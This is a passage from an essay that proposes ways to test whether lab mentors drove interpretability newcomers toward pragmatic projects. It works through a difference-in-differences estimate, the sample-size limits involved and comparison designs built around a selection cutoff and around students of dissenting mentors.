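The obvious test is to compare what newcomers worked on before and after the pivot, with and without a mentor at a lab. Azoulay and colleagues' calculation works here too. Let $p$ be the share of newcomers in each group who choose pragmatic projects:

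$$\text{effect} = (p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}})_{\text{lab mentor}} - (p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}})_{\text{other mentor}}$$

Suppose the share rises from 40% to 75% among newcomers with lab mentors and from 30% to 55% among the others. The effect of having a lab mentor is then 10 percentage points. The 25-point rise shared by both groups would be due to something that affected everybody, such as better models or disappointing results with SAEs.

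The announcement was also public, so some of the common rise could be due to people imitating Google DeepMind without ever having met its researchers. December 2025 is also the wrong dividing line for Nanda's own fellows, because he had been asking for different work since early that year. A better comparison would use the date on which each mentor's requests changed, which could often be found on old application pages.

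There may also be too few newcomers. With 40 people in each of the four groups and shares near one half, the standard error of the result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.16$$

An effect would have to exceed about 31 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. MATS planned for only about 31 interpretability fellows in its summer 2024 cohort, so researchers would need to combine several cohorts and probably several programmes.

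Nanda's selection process could show more clearly how long a mentor's influence lasts, because only about a quarter of the people in his online phase continue to the twelve weeks in person. Those who barely got in and those who barely missed out have similar ability and know the same material and evidence. If their topics still differ two years later, the twelve weeks are probably the reason. The comparison would take many rounds because only a few people in each are that close to the cutoff, and it is complicated by the fact that some of those who miss out find other mentors through the process.

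Studying students whose mentors disagree with the pivot could reveal more about its cause. David Bau's students and the fellows at the Alignment Research Center see the same new models and SAE failures as everyone else, but their mentors still value curiosity or theory. If these students and fellows move towards pragmatic projects anyway, at about the same time as Nanda's fellows, the evidence is probably persuading them. If they don't move but newcomers with lab mentors do, the mentors probably account for much of the change.
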